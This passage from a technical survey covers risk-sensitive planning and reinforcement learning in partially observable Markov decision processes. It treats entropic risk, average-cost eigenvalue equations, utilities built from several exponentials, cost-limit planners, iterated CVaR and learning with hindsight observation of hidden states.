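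Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* that, for every stationary policy, Porteus's value is an upper bound on the entropic risk of the discounted total. The policy that minimises this bound need not minimise that risk, even among stationary policies. The two criteria's optimal values differ by at most a constant times $1-\beta$ when rewards are non-negative and every policy reaches an absorbing state quickly enough.

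In one of their examples, each criterion leads to a different policy. A safe action earns nothing, and a risky action earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a trap that loses 10 at every later step. The discount factor is 0.9 and the risk parameter is 1/9. A risk-neutral agent takes the risk immediately, which is worth 0.917, compared with 0.826 for playing safe for one step first. Under Porteus's criterion, the risky action is worth −47.59 and the safe one 0, so the agent plays safe forever. Solving the recursion for the discounted total gives a policy that plays safe for 38 steps, until the risk parameter has fallen to about 0.002, and takes the risk from then on.

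### Learning Porteus's policy

The fixed $\gamma$ makes Porteus's criterion convenient for learning from experience. Let $x(s,a)$ be the exponential of $\gamma$ times the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$x(s,a)=e^{\gamma c(s,a)}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\Big[\min_{a'}x(s',a')\Big]^{\beta}.$$

The expectation over the next state is outside every nonlinear operation, so one observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. The simpler algorithm of Thoppe and colleagues moves $x(s,a)$ a small step towards that estimate after each transition. Their other algorithm learns the logarithm of $x$ and needs an auxiliary average that adapts faster than the values, because the logarithm of a single sample would be biased. Thoppe and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge with probability one when the data come from a single long trajectory.

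Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026) add convergence rates in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*. After $n$ transitions generated by a fixed behaviour policy, the expected error of either algorithm is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. They also test the algorithms on a slippery grid, where the shortest route runs beside a cliff and a fall carries a penalty of 30. With a nearly risk-neutral parameter of $10^{-4}$, the simpler algorithm behaves much like ordinary Q-learning, which favours the route along the edge. With a parameter of 10, both algorithms prefer routes farther from the cliff, and the simpler one varies less across ten runs.

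The rate hides a large constant. The proof relies on an effective contraction factor that approaches 1 as the possible values of $x$ spread out. In the example with the trap, this factor is only about $2\times10^{-9}$ below 1. For that example, the theorem for updating all entries at once, which uses step sizes $a/(n+1)$, would require $a$ to exceed $10^8$. The result shows how the error shrinks with more data but gives no useful estimate of how much data such a problem needs.

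Both papers assume that the agent sees the state. If the state is hidden, the ordinary belief can take its place, and the nested evaluation becomes

$$V(b)=\min_a\frac1\gamma\ln\sum_{s,s',o}b(s)\,e^{\gamma c(s,a)}\,T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\,e^{\gamma\beta V(b^{a,o})}.$$

This criterion is consistent, and it needs no risk belief because each evaluation involves only the current cost and the next value. But it drops hidden costs once they have occurred, so Porteus's value is no longer an upper bound. For example, if the hidden cost of plus or minus 1 has a fixed sign and is incurred at every step forever, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.9$, the discounted total is plus or minus 10. The entropic risk of that total is 9.31, but the nested value is only 4.34.

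The bound returns if the recursion runs on risk beliefs:

$$x(\theta)=\min_a\sum_o z_\gamma(\theta,a,o)\,x\big(\theta_\gamma^{a,o}\big)^{\beta}.$$

The weights $z_\gamma$ are non-negative and do not depend on $x$, so one application of the recursion still shrinks the largest difference between the logarithms of two candidate solutions by the factor $\beta$, and there is exactly one bounded solution. For any later discounted cost $D$, Jensen's inequality gives

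$$\mathbb E_\theta\big[e^{\beta\gamma D}\big]\le\big(\mathbb E_\theta\big[e^{\gamma D}\big]\big)^{\beta},$$

where the hidden state starts from $\theta$. Applying this at every step shows that $\frac1\gamma\ln x(b_0)$ is at least the entropic risk of the policy that the recursion selects. In the example with the fixed sign, it is 9.32, just above the true 9.31. A planner can thus obtain a stationary rule on risk beliefs together with a valid bound on its risk.

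The learning guarantees do not apply here. The agent receives observation $o$ with probability $P(o\mid b,a)$, but the recursion weights it by $z_\gamma(\theta,a,o)$. Correcting each sample by the ratio of these two quantities requires the model, as does computing $\theta$. The convergence proofs also assume a finite table whose entries the agent visits repeatedly, but the agent may never return to a particular risk belief.

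### Average cost as an eigenvalue

The long-run average criterion drops discounting, so the risk parameter stays at $\gamma$. Let $C_N$ be the undiscounted cost of the first $N$ steps. The agent minimises

$$\lambda=\limsup_{N\to\infty}\frac1{\gamma N}\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{\gamma C_N}\big].$$

If this limit is to be the same from every starting point, the optimal expected exponential over $N$ steps should grow like $\Lambda^N h(\theta)$, with a common growth factor $\Lambda=e^{\gamma\lambda}$ and a function $h$ that describes how favourable the starting risk belief is. Substituting this form into the finite-horizon recursion and cancelling $\Lambda^{N-1}$ gives

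$$\Lambda\,h(\theta)=\min_a\sum_o z(\theta,a,o)\,h\big(\theta^{a,o}\big).$$

With a single action and uninformative observations, $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $e^{\gamma c(s)}T(s,s')$. In general, the minimum over actions makes the eigenvalue problem nonlinear, and the unknown $h$ is a function on a continuum.

A solution settles the control problem if $h$ lies between two positive constants $m$ and $M$. Extend $h$ to unnormalised vectors by letting it scale with them. Applying the equation $N$ times shows that, for every policy,

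$$\Lambda^N h(b_0)\le\sum_{o_1,\dots,o_N}h(\sigma_N)\le M\,\mathbb E\big[e^{\gamma C_N}\big].$$

If the agent always takes a minimising action, the first inequality becomes an equality and the sum is at least $m\,\mathbb E[e^{\gamma C_N}]$. After taking logarithms and dividing by $\gamma N$, the constants vanish as $N$ grows. No policy has an average below $\lambda$, and the stationary rule that minimises the right-hand side of the equation attains $\lambda$.

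Consider again a hidden cost of plus or minus 1, with $\gamma=1$ and no observations, but let the sign switch with probability $q$ at each step. The largest eigenvalue is

$$\Lambda=(1-q)\cosh1+\sqrt{(1-q)^2\cosh^2 1-(1-2q)}.$$

The ordinary average cost is 0 for every positive $q$. The risk-sensitive average rises from 0.43 at $q=0.5$ to 0.90 at $q=0.1$ and 0.99 at $q=0.01$, because rare switches produce long runs of costly steps and the exponential gives these runs nearly all the weight.

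For finitely many visible states, *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*, by Anugu, Pang and Sassone (2026), gives an algorithm that converges to the solution of the corresponding equation at a geometric rate, provided the chain is irreducible and recurrent under every stationary policy. The algorithm stores one number per state, so applying it to the continuum of risk beliefs would first require a finite approximation.

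### Existence and mixing

*Risk sensitive control of discrete time partially observed Markov processes* (Di Masi and Stettner, 1998; journal version 1999) proved that the partially observed equation has solutions. It approaches the average cost through discounted problems, letting $\beta$ tend to 1. Bäuerle and Rieder attribute the same method to Hernández-Hernández (1999) and to Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández (2005), who treat finite states and actions. Bäuerle and Rieder's summary does not give the mixing conditions of those two papers.

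The approach needs more care than it does for expected cost, where one multiplies the discounted value by $1-\beta$ and takes the limit as $\beta \to 1$. Here the risk parameter declines from $\gamma$ to 0 within each discounted problem, however close $\beta$ is to 1, so that limit averages over all the smaller risk parameters. If the sign is redrawn at every step and $\gamma=1$, the limit is 0.23, but the correct average cost is 0.43. The ratio $J(\theta_0,\gamma)/J(\theta_0,\beta\gamma)$, for some reference belief $\theta_0$, gives the correct value because it isolates the growth from one step at full risk aversion. In this example the ratio is $\cosh 1$ for every $\beta$, and its logarithm is 0.43.

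To obtain $h$ as well, the proof takes the limit of $J(\theta,\gamma)/J(\theta_0,\gamma)$, and this is where mixing comes in. The ratio must stay between positive bounds as $\beta$ tends to 1. For a finite POMDP it is enough that some $\delta>0$ satisfies

$$T(s,a,s')\ge\delta\,T(r,a,s')\qquad\text{for all }s,r,a,s'.$$

Under an action, then, a state that is reachable in one step from somewhere is reachable from everywhere, with comparable probability. Let $w$ be the difference between the highest and lowest cost of a step. For the same action and observation, each entry of the updated risk belief from one starting point is at least $\delta e^{-\gamma w}$ times the corresponding entry from any other, before normalisation. The value function scales with the risk belief and never decreases when an entry grows, so the same factor bounds the ratio of the two values. In units of cost, the starting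 belief changes the optimal entropic risk by at most

$$w+\frac1\gamma\ln\frac1\delta,$$

whatever the horizon. For the switching sign with $q=0.1$ this is 4.2, which is negligible per step over a long run. The bound grows without limit as $q$ tends to 0.

*Small parameter limit for ergodic, discrete-time, partially observed, risk-sensitive control problems*, by Albertini, Dai Pra and Prior, restates a version for continuous states, an existence theorem that appears to be Di Masi and Stettner's. The theorem requires transition probabilities into any set to be comparable across all states and actions and to vary continuously with the action. It also requires a bounded, uniformly continuous cost and sensor noise with a positive density. The equation then has a bounded, continuous solution in logarithmic form, and an optimal policy depends only on the normalised risk belief. The paper also extends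 the small-noise limit to this criterion, showing that the solutions converge along subsequences to those of a deterministic game with a long-run average payoff.

Albertini and colleagues call the comparability condition the most restrictive of their assumptions. They describe it as trivial for finite states and actions, but as written it rules out any transition that is possible from one state and impossible from another. The machine-replacement problem violates it, since a failed machine stays failed until the controller replaces it. However, the controller can replace the machine from any risk belief at cost $c_r$, and a working machine is the best starting state. The entropic risks from any two starting beliefs therefore differ by at most $c_r$, so a reset that is always available can provide the necessary bound without comparable transitions.

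Without any such mechanism, the equation can fail to have a solution. If the sign of the hidden cost never switches, the average is −1 for an agent that knows the sign is negative and 1 for an agent that knows it is positive, so no single $\Lambda$ fits both. If the agent is unsure of the sign, the long-run average is 1, however unlikely the positive sign is. With a one-in-a-million chance of the positive sign, for example, the average entropic risk over $N$ steps is about $1-13.8/N$ for large $N$. For finite chains with visible states, *Discounted Approximations for Risk-Sensitive Average Criteria in Markov Decision Chains* shows that discounted approximations converge to the optimal average cost regardless of which states can reach each other, although that optimum may depend on the starting state.

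The condition on $\delta$ also fails whenever part of the hidden state is an unknown constant, such as the quality of a component or the parameter of a demand distribution. Bäuerle and Rieder's discounted theorem covers these problems, but the average-cost theorem with comparable transitions does not. The prior probability of a bad constant may have no effect on the average-cost criterion as long as it is positive.

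## Other utility functions and risk measures

An agent with exponential utility can summarize its past costs as one weight per hidden state, but most other utility functions require it to track the distribution of its past cost for each hidden state.

Let the agent minimise $\mathbb E[U(C)]$ for some increasing function $U$ of the total cost, convex if the agent is risk-averse. At step $t$ the agent has to minimise

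$$\sum_{s,k}\mu_t(s,k)\;\mathbb E\big[U(k+F_t)\mid h_t,\,s_t=s\big],$$

where $\mu_t(s,k)$ is again the joint distribution of the hidden state and the cost so far, and $F_t$ is the cost still to come. With $U(C)=C$ the agent can reduce $\mu_t$ to the ordinary belief, and with $U(C)=e^{\gamma C}$ to the risk belief.

Quadratic utility is the next easiest case. If $k$ is the past cost and $F$ the future cost, then $(k+F)^2=k^2+2kF+F^2$. The first term does not depend on later actions, so for each state the agent needs only the state's probability and that probability times the mean past cost in the state. A finite list of numbers per state is enough whenever $U(k+F)$ is a finite sum of products in which one factor depends only on $k$ and the other only on $F$. The only continuous functions that split this way are exponentials, polynomials, sines, cosines, and sums and products of these.

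An agent with a limit on its total cost needs to know more about its past costs than the mean of $e^{K_t}$, where $K_t$ is the cost so far. Suppose the agent wants to maximize its probability of keeping the total cost at or below 2.5. It can take a safe action that costs 1 or a gamble that costs 0 or 1.4 with equal probability, regardless of the history. In one history, the cost so far is 1.434 for certain. In another, it is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. The mean of $e^{K_t}$ is 4.19 in both histories, so an exponential-utility agent with $\gamma=1$ gambles after both. The agent with the limit should play safe after the first history, because the safe action is certain to keep it within the limit and the gamble has only a 50% chance of doing so. After the second history it should gamble, which raises its chance from 50% to 75%.

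### Tracking the state and the cost together

Bäuerle and Rieder solve the general problem by making $\mu_t$ the agent's summary of its past. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns $\mu$ into $\mu^{a,o}$, as in their derivation of the risk belief. Summing $\mu$ over the costs gives the ordinary belief $b$. For a finite POMDP without discounting, their Bellman equation is

$$V_t(\mu)=\min_a\sum_oP(o\mid b,a)\,V_{t+1}\big(\mu^{a,o}\big),\qquad V_N(\mu)=\sum_{s,k}U(k)\,\mu(s,k).$$

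The recursion has no term for the cost of the current step because the agent incurs a single cost, $U(K_N)$, at the end. The pair $(s_t,K_t)$ is itself a hidden Markov chain, so the problem is an ordinary expected-cost POMDP with more states, and the posterior over those states is a sufficient statistic. The value function is again piecewise linear and concave, so the exact and point-based planners for expected cost apply unchanged.

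With discounting, the agent also has to know the current discount $\beta^n$, because it determines how much the next cost adds to the total. Bäuerle and Rieder find that when $U$ is a power of the total cost, the agent can divide its accumulated cost by $\beta^n$ and no longer needs the discount as a separate variable, though it still needs the whole joint distribution.

Their worked example is the house seller, whose unknown market determines both the offers and the unobserved cost of each rejection. The seller maximises the expected utility of the accepted offer minus the rejection costs, with $U$ now concave because it applies to money received, and has to take the last offer if no earlier one was good enough. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that the best rule is a reservation level: the seller accepts an offer $x$ if

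$$\sum_{m,k}\mu(m,k)\,U(x-k)$$

is at least the expected utility of waiting, where $m$ is the market and $k$ the cost so far. They compute the levels backwards from the last offer.

In a small version of the problem, the market is brisk or slow with equal probability, and each offer is 80, 90 or 120 thousand. These offers have probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in a brisk market and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in a slow one. Rejecting an offer costs nothing in a brisk market and 10 thousand in a slow one. The seller has logarithmic utility, and one more offer will follow the current one.

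| Rejections so far | Probability that the market is slow | Reservation level, log utility | Reservation level, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 90.7 | 93 |
| Two offers of 90 | 0.5 | 88.7 | 93 |

An offer of 90 is equally likely in both markets, so the seller learns nothing about the market from the two rejections. The rejections still change the decision. The seller turns down 90 in the first case but takes it in the second, because in a slow market the seller has already lost 20 and a further loss there would hurt more.

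This example needs less memory than the general method uses. The cost so far is the number of rejections times the cost of each, so the posterior for the market and a count of the rejections determine the joint distribution. The same is true of any problem where the hidden state never changes and the agent knows which actions it took. If the market could switch between brisk and slow, the seller would have to track the joint distribution itself.

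### Several risk beliefs at once

Laschos and colleagues take a middle route. They consider utilities that are sums of $m$ exponentials,

$$U(C)=\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\operatorname{sign}(\gamma_i)\,e^{\gamma_iC},\qquad w_i>0,$$

where the sign makes every term increase with cost. Expectation is linear, so the agent can handle each exponential separately. It keeps $m$ risk beliefs $\sigma^1,\dots,\sigma^m$, one for each $\gamma_i$, and updates them all after every observation. Written for unnormalised vectors, the Bellman equation is

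$$J_t(\sigma^1,\dots,\sigma^m)=\min_a\sum_oJ_{t+1}\big(U^1_{a,o}\sigma^1,\dots,U^m_{a,o}\sigma^m\big),$$

$$J_N=\sum_iw_i\operatorname{sign}(\gamma_i)\sum_s\sigma^i(s),$$

where $U^i_{a,o}$ is the update matrix for risk parameter $\gamma_i$. The vectors share one sequence of actions, so the agent cannot solve $m$ separate problems and combine the answers.

With a sum of two exponentials, an agent's attitude to risk can change with its past losses. Suppose the agent minimises the expected value of $U(C)=e^{0.2C}+0.01\,e^{2C}$ and must choose between paying 1 and a gamble in which it pays 0 or 1.4 with equal probability. The gamble gives a lower expected value for the first term, and paying 1 gives a lower value for the second. If the agent knows that it has already paid $K$, the first term is multiplied by $e^{0.2K}$ and the second by $e^{2K}$. The agent therefore gambles when $K$ is below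 about 0.83 and pays 1 when it is above.

The example also shows that the agent must not normalise each risk belief separately. With only one hidden state, the two risk beliefs are the numbers $e^{0.2K}$ and $e^{2K}$, and rescaling both to 1 would erase $K$. The agent may still divide all $m$ risk beliefs by a common factor. Laschos and colleagues normalise each risk belief but keep its scale as an extra running cost.

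They compare the memory required with that of Bäuerle and Rieder's method, which stores one number for every level of a discretised cost instead of $m$ numbers per hidden state. For example, in a problem with 10 hidden states and 20 steps, where each step costs between 0 and 5, the total cost lies between 0 and 100.

| Summary of the past | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| Ordinary belief, or one risk belief | 10 |
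| Two exponentials | 20 |
| Five exponentials | 50 |
| Joint distribution, costs in whole units | 1,010 |
| Joint distribution, costs in tenths | 10,010 |

A computer can easily update 10,010 numbers, but planning over every distribution they could describe is much harder. For that kind of planning, a shorter summary allows smaller linear programs and a denser set of sample points. A shorter summary helps less when a planner searches forward from a known starting belief, because the number of histories it must visit depends on the actions and observations and is the same for every summary.

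Other utilities can be handled by approximation. If two utility functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ over the range of possible totals, the best policy for one is within $2\varepsilon$ of the optimum for the other. (Laschos and colleagues give the same $2\varepsilon$ for a policy that is itself only $\varepsilon$-optimal, but the errors then add up to $3\varepsilon$.)

Requiring positive weights limits what such sums can approximate. It makes the slope of $U$ a convex function of cost, so the slope can never rise and then fall. But the slope of a utility that penalises crossing a budget does rise and then fall, because the utility is flat, rises steeply at the limit and is flat again. If total costs are whole numbers and at least two of them lie on each side of the limit, every sum with positive weights misses the step at some total by at least a quarter of the step's height, however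 many exponentials it contains.

In a finite POMDP, the recursion also works for negative weights. Sums of exponentials with weights of either sign can approximate any continuous utility on a bounded range. A sum with as many exponentials as there are possible totals can match any utility exactly, but the agent then stores as many numbers as the joint distribution contains. The weights may also be large and of opposite signs, which magnifies rounding errors.

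### Planning for a cost limit

Planners that work with the joint distribution directly have no trouble with a step. Liu and Koenig (2006), in *Functional Value Iteration for Decision-Theoretic Planning with General Utility Functions*, introduced such a method for visible states and utilities made of straight-line pieces. Marecki and Varakantham (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, extended it to POMDPs. An ordinary planner stores one number per hidden state for each plan. Functional value iteration stores a function of the agent's remaining budget or wealth $x$ instead. If a plan starts with action $a$ and continues with plan $\alpha_o$ after observation $o$, its function is

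$$\alpha(s,x)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_oO(s',a,o)\,\alpha_o\big(s',\,x-c(s,a)\big).$$

Laschos and colleagues list Marecki and Varakantham's model among those in which the agent observes its running cost, while Hou and colleagues describe the algorithm as one for unobserved costs. The functions can be used in both cases. An agent that sees its wealth evaluates them at one value of $x$ under the ordinary belief, and an agent that does not see it averages them over the joint distribution.

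Hou and colleagues adapted the method to an agent that maximizes its probability of reaching a goal within a budget. Each function is then a step function that gives the probability of success for every remaining budget, which makes it easy to store and compare. They also wrote a depth-first search that starts from the initial belief and visits only the joint distributions that the agent can reach. In both versions of their model, the agent notices when it has exceeded its budget and stops. When costs are otherwise hidden, this does not help the agent, because it can no longer succeed.

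They generated random POMDPs with 50 to 400 states, two actions per state and costs from 1 to 10, and gave each planner ten minutes per problem. Each entry in the next table gives the average probability of success and the average running time over 50 problems with 100 states. The budget is a multiple of the minimum cost of reaching the goal in a deterministic version of the problem. The point-based planner is functional value iteration restricted to 1,000 sample beliefs.

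| Budget | Search, costs hidden | Search, costs seen | Point-based, costs hidden | Point-based, costs seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.160 (0.2 s) | 0.163 (0.4 s) | 0.160 (1.1 s) | 0.163 (2.8 s) |
| 1.50 | 0.205 (3.9 s) | 0.214 (8.7 s) | 0.205 (2.8 s) | 0.213 (11.5 s) |
| 1.75 | 0.227 (35 s) | 0.231 (73 s) | 0.228 (18 s) | 0.248 (43 s) |
| 2.00 | 0.214 (132 s) | 0.226 (183 s) | 0.248 (171 s) | 0.279 (155 s) |

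The search solved every problem at the two smaller budgets, so those entries are true optima. At those budgets, seeing the costs raised the probability of success by a relative 2% and 4% but took about twice the computing time. At the larger budgets, the search ran out of time on up to a fifth of the problems, and Hou and colleagues counted each of these as a success probability of zero. This is why the search's average drops as the budget rises from 1.75 to 2.00, even though a larger budget cannot lower the optimal probability of success.

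Exact functional value iteration did much worse because it plans for every possible belief, not just the reachable ones. At a budget of 1.50 with hidden costs, it solved 3 of the 50 problems, or 5 when it discarded dominated plans.

The other tests were ten navigation problems from a planning competition and ten taxi problems based on real data. A taxi driver chooses between ten zones and sees only a noisy signal of how easy it is to find passengers in them. The search solved half of the taxi problems and reached an average success probability of 0.317 with or without observed costs. The point-based planner reached 0.189 with hidden costs and 0.041 with observed costs. More information cannot lower the best achievable probability, so the drop is a failure of the planner. Observing costs increases the number of possible beliefs, and 1,000 sample points probably covered too few of them.

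An exponential-utility agent can give a guarantee about a cost limit without tracking the joint distribution. For every $\gamma>0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(C\ge\ell)\le e^{\gamma(\rho_\gamma(C)-\ell)},$$

so minimising entropic risk minimises an upper bound on the chance of reaching cost $\ell$. The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example with a limit of 2.5, it is 0.87 for gambling after either history at $\gamma=1$, while the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25. It is 0.94 for playing safe after the first history, although the agent then cannot exceed the limit at all.

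### Risk measured one step at a time

A different approach keeps the ordinary belief and changes the objective. Ruszczyński (2018), in *Risk-Averse Control of Partially Observable Markov Systems*, sets out a theory from joint work with Jingnan Fan, in which the Bellman equation is

$$v_t(b)=\min_a\Big\{r_t(b,a)+\rho_t\big[v_{t+1}(b^{a,o})\big]\Big\}.$$

The term $r_t$ measures the risk of the immediate cost when the state has distribution $b$. The mapping $\rho_t$ measures the risk of the next value when the observation $o$ has probability $P(o\mid b,a)$. Either can be an entropic risk, a conditional value at risk (CVaR), or the mean plus a penalty for upward deviations. The degree of risk aversion may depend on the belief.

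Fan and Ruszczyński derive this form from conditions on how an agent ranks streams of costs. One condition is time consistency, which requires that if one stream looks better than another from tomorrow on, whatever happens in between, and both cost the same today, then the first must look better today. Time consistency alone allows measures that are useless for control. In Ruszczyński's example, an agent evaluates tomorrow's cost as if the state could not change, which is consistent but ignores the transition probabilities. Fan and Ruszczyński therefore compare future costs by their conditional distributions.

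Two further conditions rule out exponential utility of a hidden total cost. First, if a policy depends only on the belief, its value must also depend on the history only through the belief. The example of two histories with the same belief violates this condition. Second, the risk of a hidden cost today must add to the risk of all later costs, so the measure cannot reflect any correlation between them.

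The conflict disappears when the agent observes its costs. In Ruszczyński's machine-replacement example, the controller cannot see whether the machine is good or bad, but it observes each period's cost, which tends to be higher for a bad machine. If the ratio of the good machine's cost density to the bad machine's never increases with the cost, the best rule is to replace the machine once the probability that it is good falls to a threshold. The numerical illustration measures risk by the mean plus a penalty for upward deviations. If it used entropic risk with a constant $\gamma$, the same recursion would give the exact entropic risk of the total cost, because the controller observes the costs.

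The second example, from Darinka Dentcheva and Curtis McGinity, is a clinical trial to find the best dose of a toxic drug. Each patient's response, toxic or not, updates the belief about the best dose. The loss for each patient is the distance between the given dose and the best one. In the risk-averse version, $\rho_t$ takes the worse of the two possible responses, while $r_t$ is the average distance under the belief. This version guards against an unfavourable response, but it accounts for a patient's uncertain overdose only through its average. Ruszczyński notes that another risk measure could replace that average.

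Pariente and Indelman's online planners for iterated CVaR also use the plain average for $r_t$, with CVaR as $\rho_t$. The table below applies several measures to ten payments, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent makes no decisions and never sees the payments, but in two cases a sensor reveals payment signs in advance.

| Ten payments of ±1 | Entropic risk of the total, γ = 1 | Entropic risk step by step on the ordinary belief, γ = 1 | CVaR of the total, worst half | Iterated CVaR, worst half |
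|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed sign, never revealed | 9.31 | 4.34 | 10 | 0 |
| One fixed sign, revealed at the start | 9.31 | 9.31 | 10 | 10 |
| New sign each time, never revealed | 4.34 | 4.34 | 2.46 | 0 |
| New sign each time, revealed before each payment | 4.34 | 4.34 | 2.46 | 10 |

The risk measures of the total cost depend only on the costs the agent incurs, whereas iterated CVaR depends entirely on what the agent learns. It is 0 if the sensor is off and 10 if it is on. An agent that minimises iterated CVaR would therefore accept an extra cost of almost 10 to switch off a sensor whose readings it cannot act on. The step-by-step entropic agent would accept an extra cost of about 5 to avoid learning a fixed sign. An agent with exponential utility on the total cost would accept no extra cost, since free information never makes it worse off.

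The last row also shows how iterated CVaR compounds. It counts only the bad half of the outcomes at every step, which here means ten bad signs in a row, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. This can be a sensible objective if the agent must be ready for a bad turn at every stage, but it can make the agent far more cautious about the total than the "worst half" setting suggests.

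An advantage of these methods is that they work with existing software. A particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of sampled states, needs no cost levels or exponential weights, and an engineer can change the degree of risk aversion without modifying the filter. Pariente and Indelman extend three standard online planners this way, and in their experiments the new planners have lower tail risk than the risk-neutral originals. Their sparse-sampling planner has an error bound. Its running time is exponential in the horizon, as it is for expected cost, but the bound also worsens quickly as the agent becomes more risk-averse. With five steps to go, one factor in the bound is 15 for a risk-neutral agent and 12,345 for an agent that considers only the worst tenth of outcomes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the risk-averse agent needs nearly seven million times as many samples for the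 same guarantee, although its actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

Pariente and Indelman chose the iterated measure because the recursions for the CVaR of the total are hard to compute. The joint distribution offers another way to that target. For a tail fraction $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_w\Big\{w+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(C-w,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For each fixed $w$, the agent minimises the expectation of a piecewise linear function with two pieces, which functional value iteration can handle. A one-dimensional search over $w$ then gives the policy with the lowest CVaR of the total cost. The planner must solve a problem on the joint distribution for each $w$ it tries, whereas exponential utility requires solving only one problem, with one number per hidden state.

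## Learning when hidden states are revealed afterwards

Every planning method so far requires the transition and observation probabilities in advance. An agent that has to learn them cannot count transitions between states it never sees. Zhang and colleagues remove this difficulty by showing the agent the hidden states of each episode after it ends. They present their algorithm, Beta Vector Value Iteration (BVVI), as the first for risk-sensitive POMDPs with a proven bound on regret. Regret is the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the optimal policy over all training episodes.

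### Hindsight observation

*Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up for agents that maximise expected reward. During each training episode, the agent chooses its actions from past actions and observations, as in any POMDP. When the episode ends, it receives the full sequence of hidden states and can use it to improve its policy. After training, it no longer receives the hidden states, even at the end of an episode.

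Without such help, learning can take exponentially many episodes. Consider a lock that opens after one particular sequence of ten actions, with four possible actions at each step. The agent observes nothing informative until the end, when it sees whether the lock has opened, so it may have to try all $4^{10}$ sequences, about a million. If the agent also learns after each attempt which step contained its first wrong action, every failure rules out one action at one step. There are only 30 wrong actions, so an agent that never repeats a known mistake fails at most 30 times.

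Lee and colleagues also attribute the difficulty of general POMDPs to the learner never finding out which observations belong to which states. Other researchers assume instead that the observations reveal enough about the states. Their guarantees get worse as the observations become less informative, whereas hindsight observation works even if the observations contain almost no information about the states.

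The assumption is realistic when training provides information that the finished system will lack. A robot may have to act on camera images, but a simulator can supply the position of every object during training, and a laboratory can add lidar or motion capture. In a data centre, the scheduler has to assign a job to a server before the job's running time is known, but the logs record that time once the job has finished.

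A simulator could even reveal each state immediately. Lee and colleagues show that this makes learning no easier in the worst case, because the final policy must still work from observations. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024), a later paper that uses the same assumption, also requires the policy to work from observations. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) studies a related set-up in which the learner receives additional observations afterwards.

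Partial information after the episode may not be enough for learning. In the machine-replacement problem, an inspection at the end of a shift would show that a machine has failed, but not when, and the agent needs the time of the failure to count transitions. Even if the hidden states are fully revealed afterwards, the agent still needs the risk belief during the episode instead of the ordinary belief, because it learns its accumulated cost only after its last decision.

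### The beta vector

The beta vector is $G_t(s)$ from earlier. For a fixed policy and history $h_t$, it gives the expected exponential of the remaining cost from each hidden state. An exact planner also stores beta vectors for its plans.

Risk-neutral planners use the alpha vector, whose entries are expected future costs. If the policy takes action $a$ after $h_t$, and a superscript $o$ marks the vector that applies after the next observation, the two recursions are

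$$\alpha_t(s)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_o O(s',a,o)\,\alpha^{o}_{t+1}(s'),\qquad \alpha_N(s)=0,$$

$$G_t(s)=e^{\gamma c(s,a)}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_o O(s',a,o)\,G^{o}_{t+1}(s'),\qquad G_N(s)=1.$$

Costs add to the alpha vector and multiply the beta vector. Setting $\gamma=0$ makes every entry of the beta vector 1, so it does not recover the alpha vector. The alpha vector is the limit of $(G_t-1)/\gamma$ as $\gamma$ tends to 0.

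Zhang and colleagues' contribution was to use the beta vector's recursion to measure how errors in a learned model affect risk. They describe the vector as a new analytical tool, but the recursion follows directly from the adjoint process that control theorists already used.

This is useful because the value of a policy depends on the history, and there are too many histories to learn about one by one. With two actions and two observations, an agent about to take its tenth action could have any of $4^9=262{,}144$ histories. To estimate a separate value for each from experience, it would need to visit each one many times.

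In the recursion for $G_t(s)$, however, the history determines only the agent's action and the vector that follows. The unknown probabilities depend on the hidden state, so each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, it improves the same estimate, whatever history led there. With two hidden states and two actions, it has four transition distributions to learn per step. But it can pool its experience this way only if it finds out afterwards which states it visited.

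### One episode of the algorithm

Zhang and colleagues maximise rewards between 0 and 1. Setting $c=1-r$ turns these into costs in the same range. The description here covers a risk-averse agent, with $\gamma>0$. The agent knows the cost function and trains for $M$ episodes of $N$ steps each. The probabilities may differ from step to step, so the agent keeps separate counts for each step.

**Estimating the model.** Let $n_t(s,a)$ be the number of past episodes in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, and $n_t(s)$ the number in which it was in state $s$ at step $t$. The estimate $\hat T_t(s,a,s')$ is the fraction of the $n_t(s,a)$ episodes in which the next state was $s'$. The agent estimates the observation probabilities $\hat O$ and the initial distribution in the same way.

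The agent starts from the estimated initial distribution and works forward in time, computing a risk belief $\hat\sigma$ for every possible history. It uses the usual update, with estimated probabilities in place of the true ones.

**Setting the bonus.** The agent should try actions whose effects it doesn't yet know well, so the algorithm makes them look cheaper than the data suggest. The size of this bonus is

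$$\eta_t(s,a)=\big(e^{\gamma(N-t)}-1\big)\,\min\Big\{1,\;u_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat T_t(s,a,s')\,v_{t+1}(s')\Big\},$$

$$u_t(s,a)=\min\Big\{1,\,3\sqrt{\tfrac{|S|NL}{n_t(s,a)}}\Big\},\qquad v_t(s)=\min\Big\{1,\,3\sqrt{\tfrac{|\Omega|NL}{n_t(s)}}\Big\}.$$

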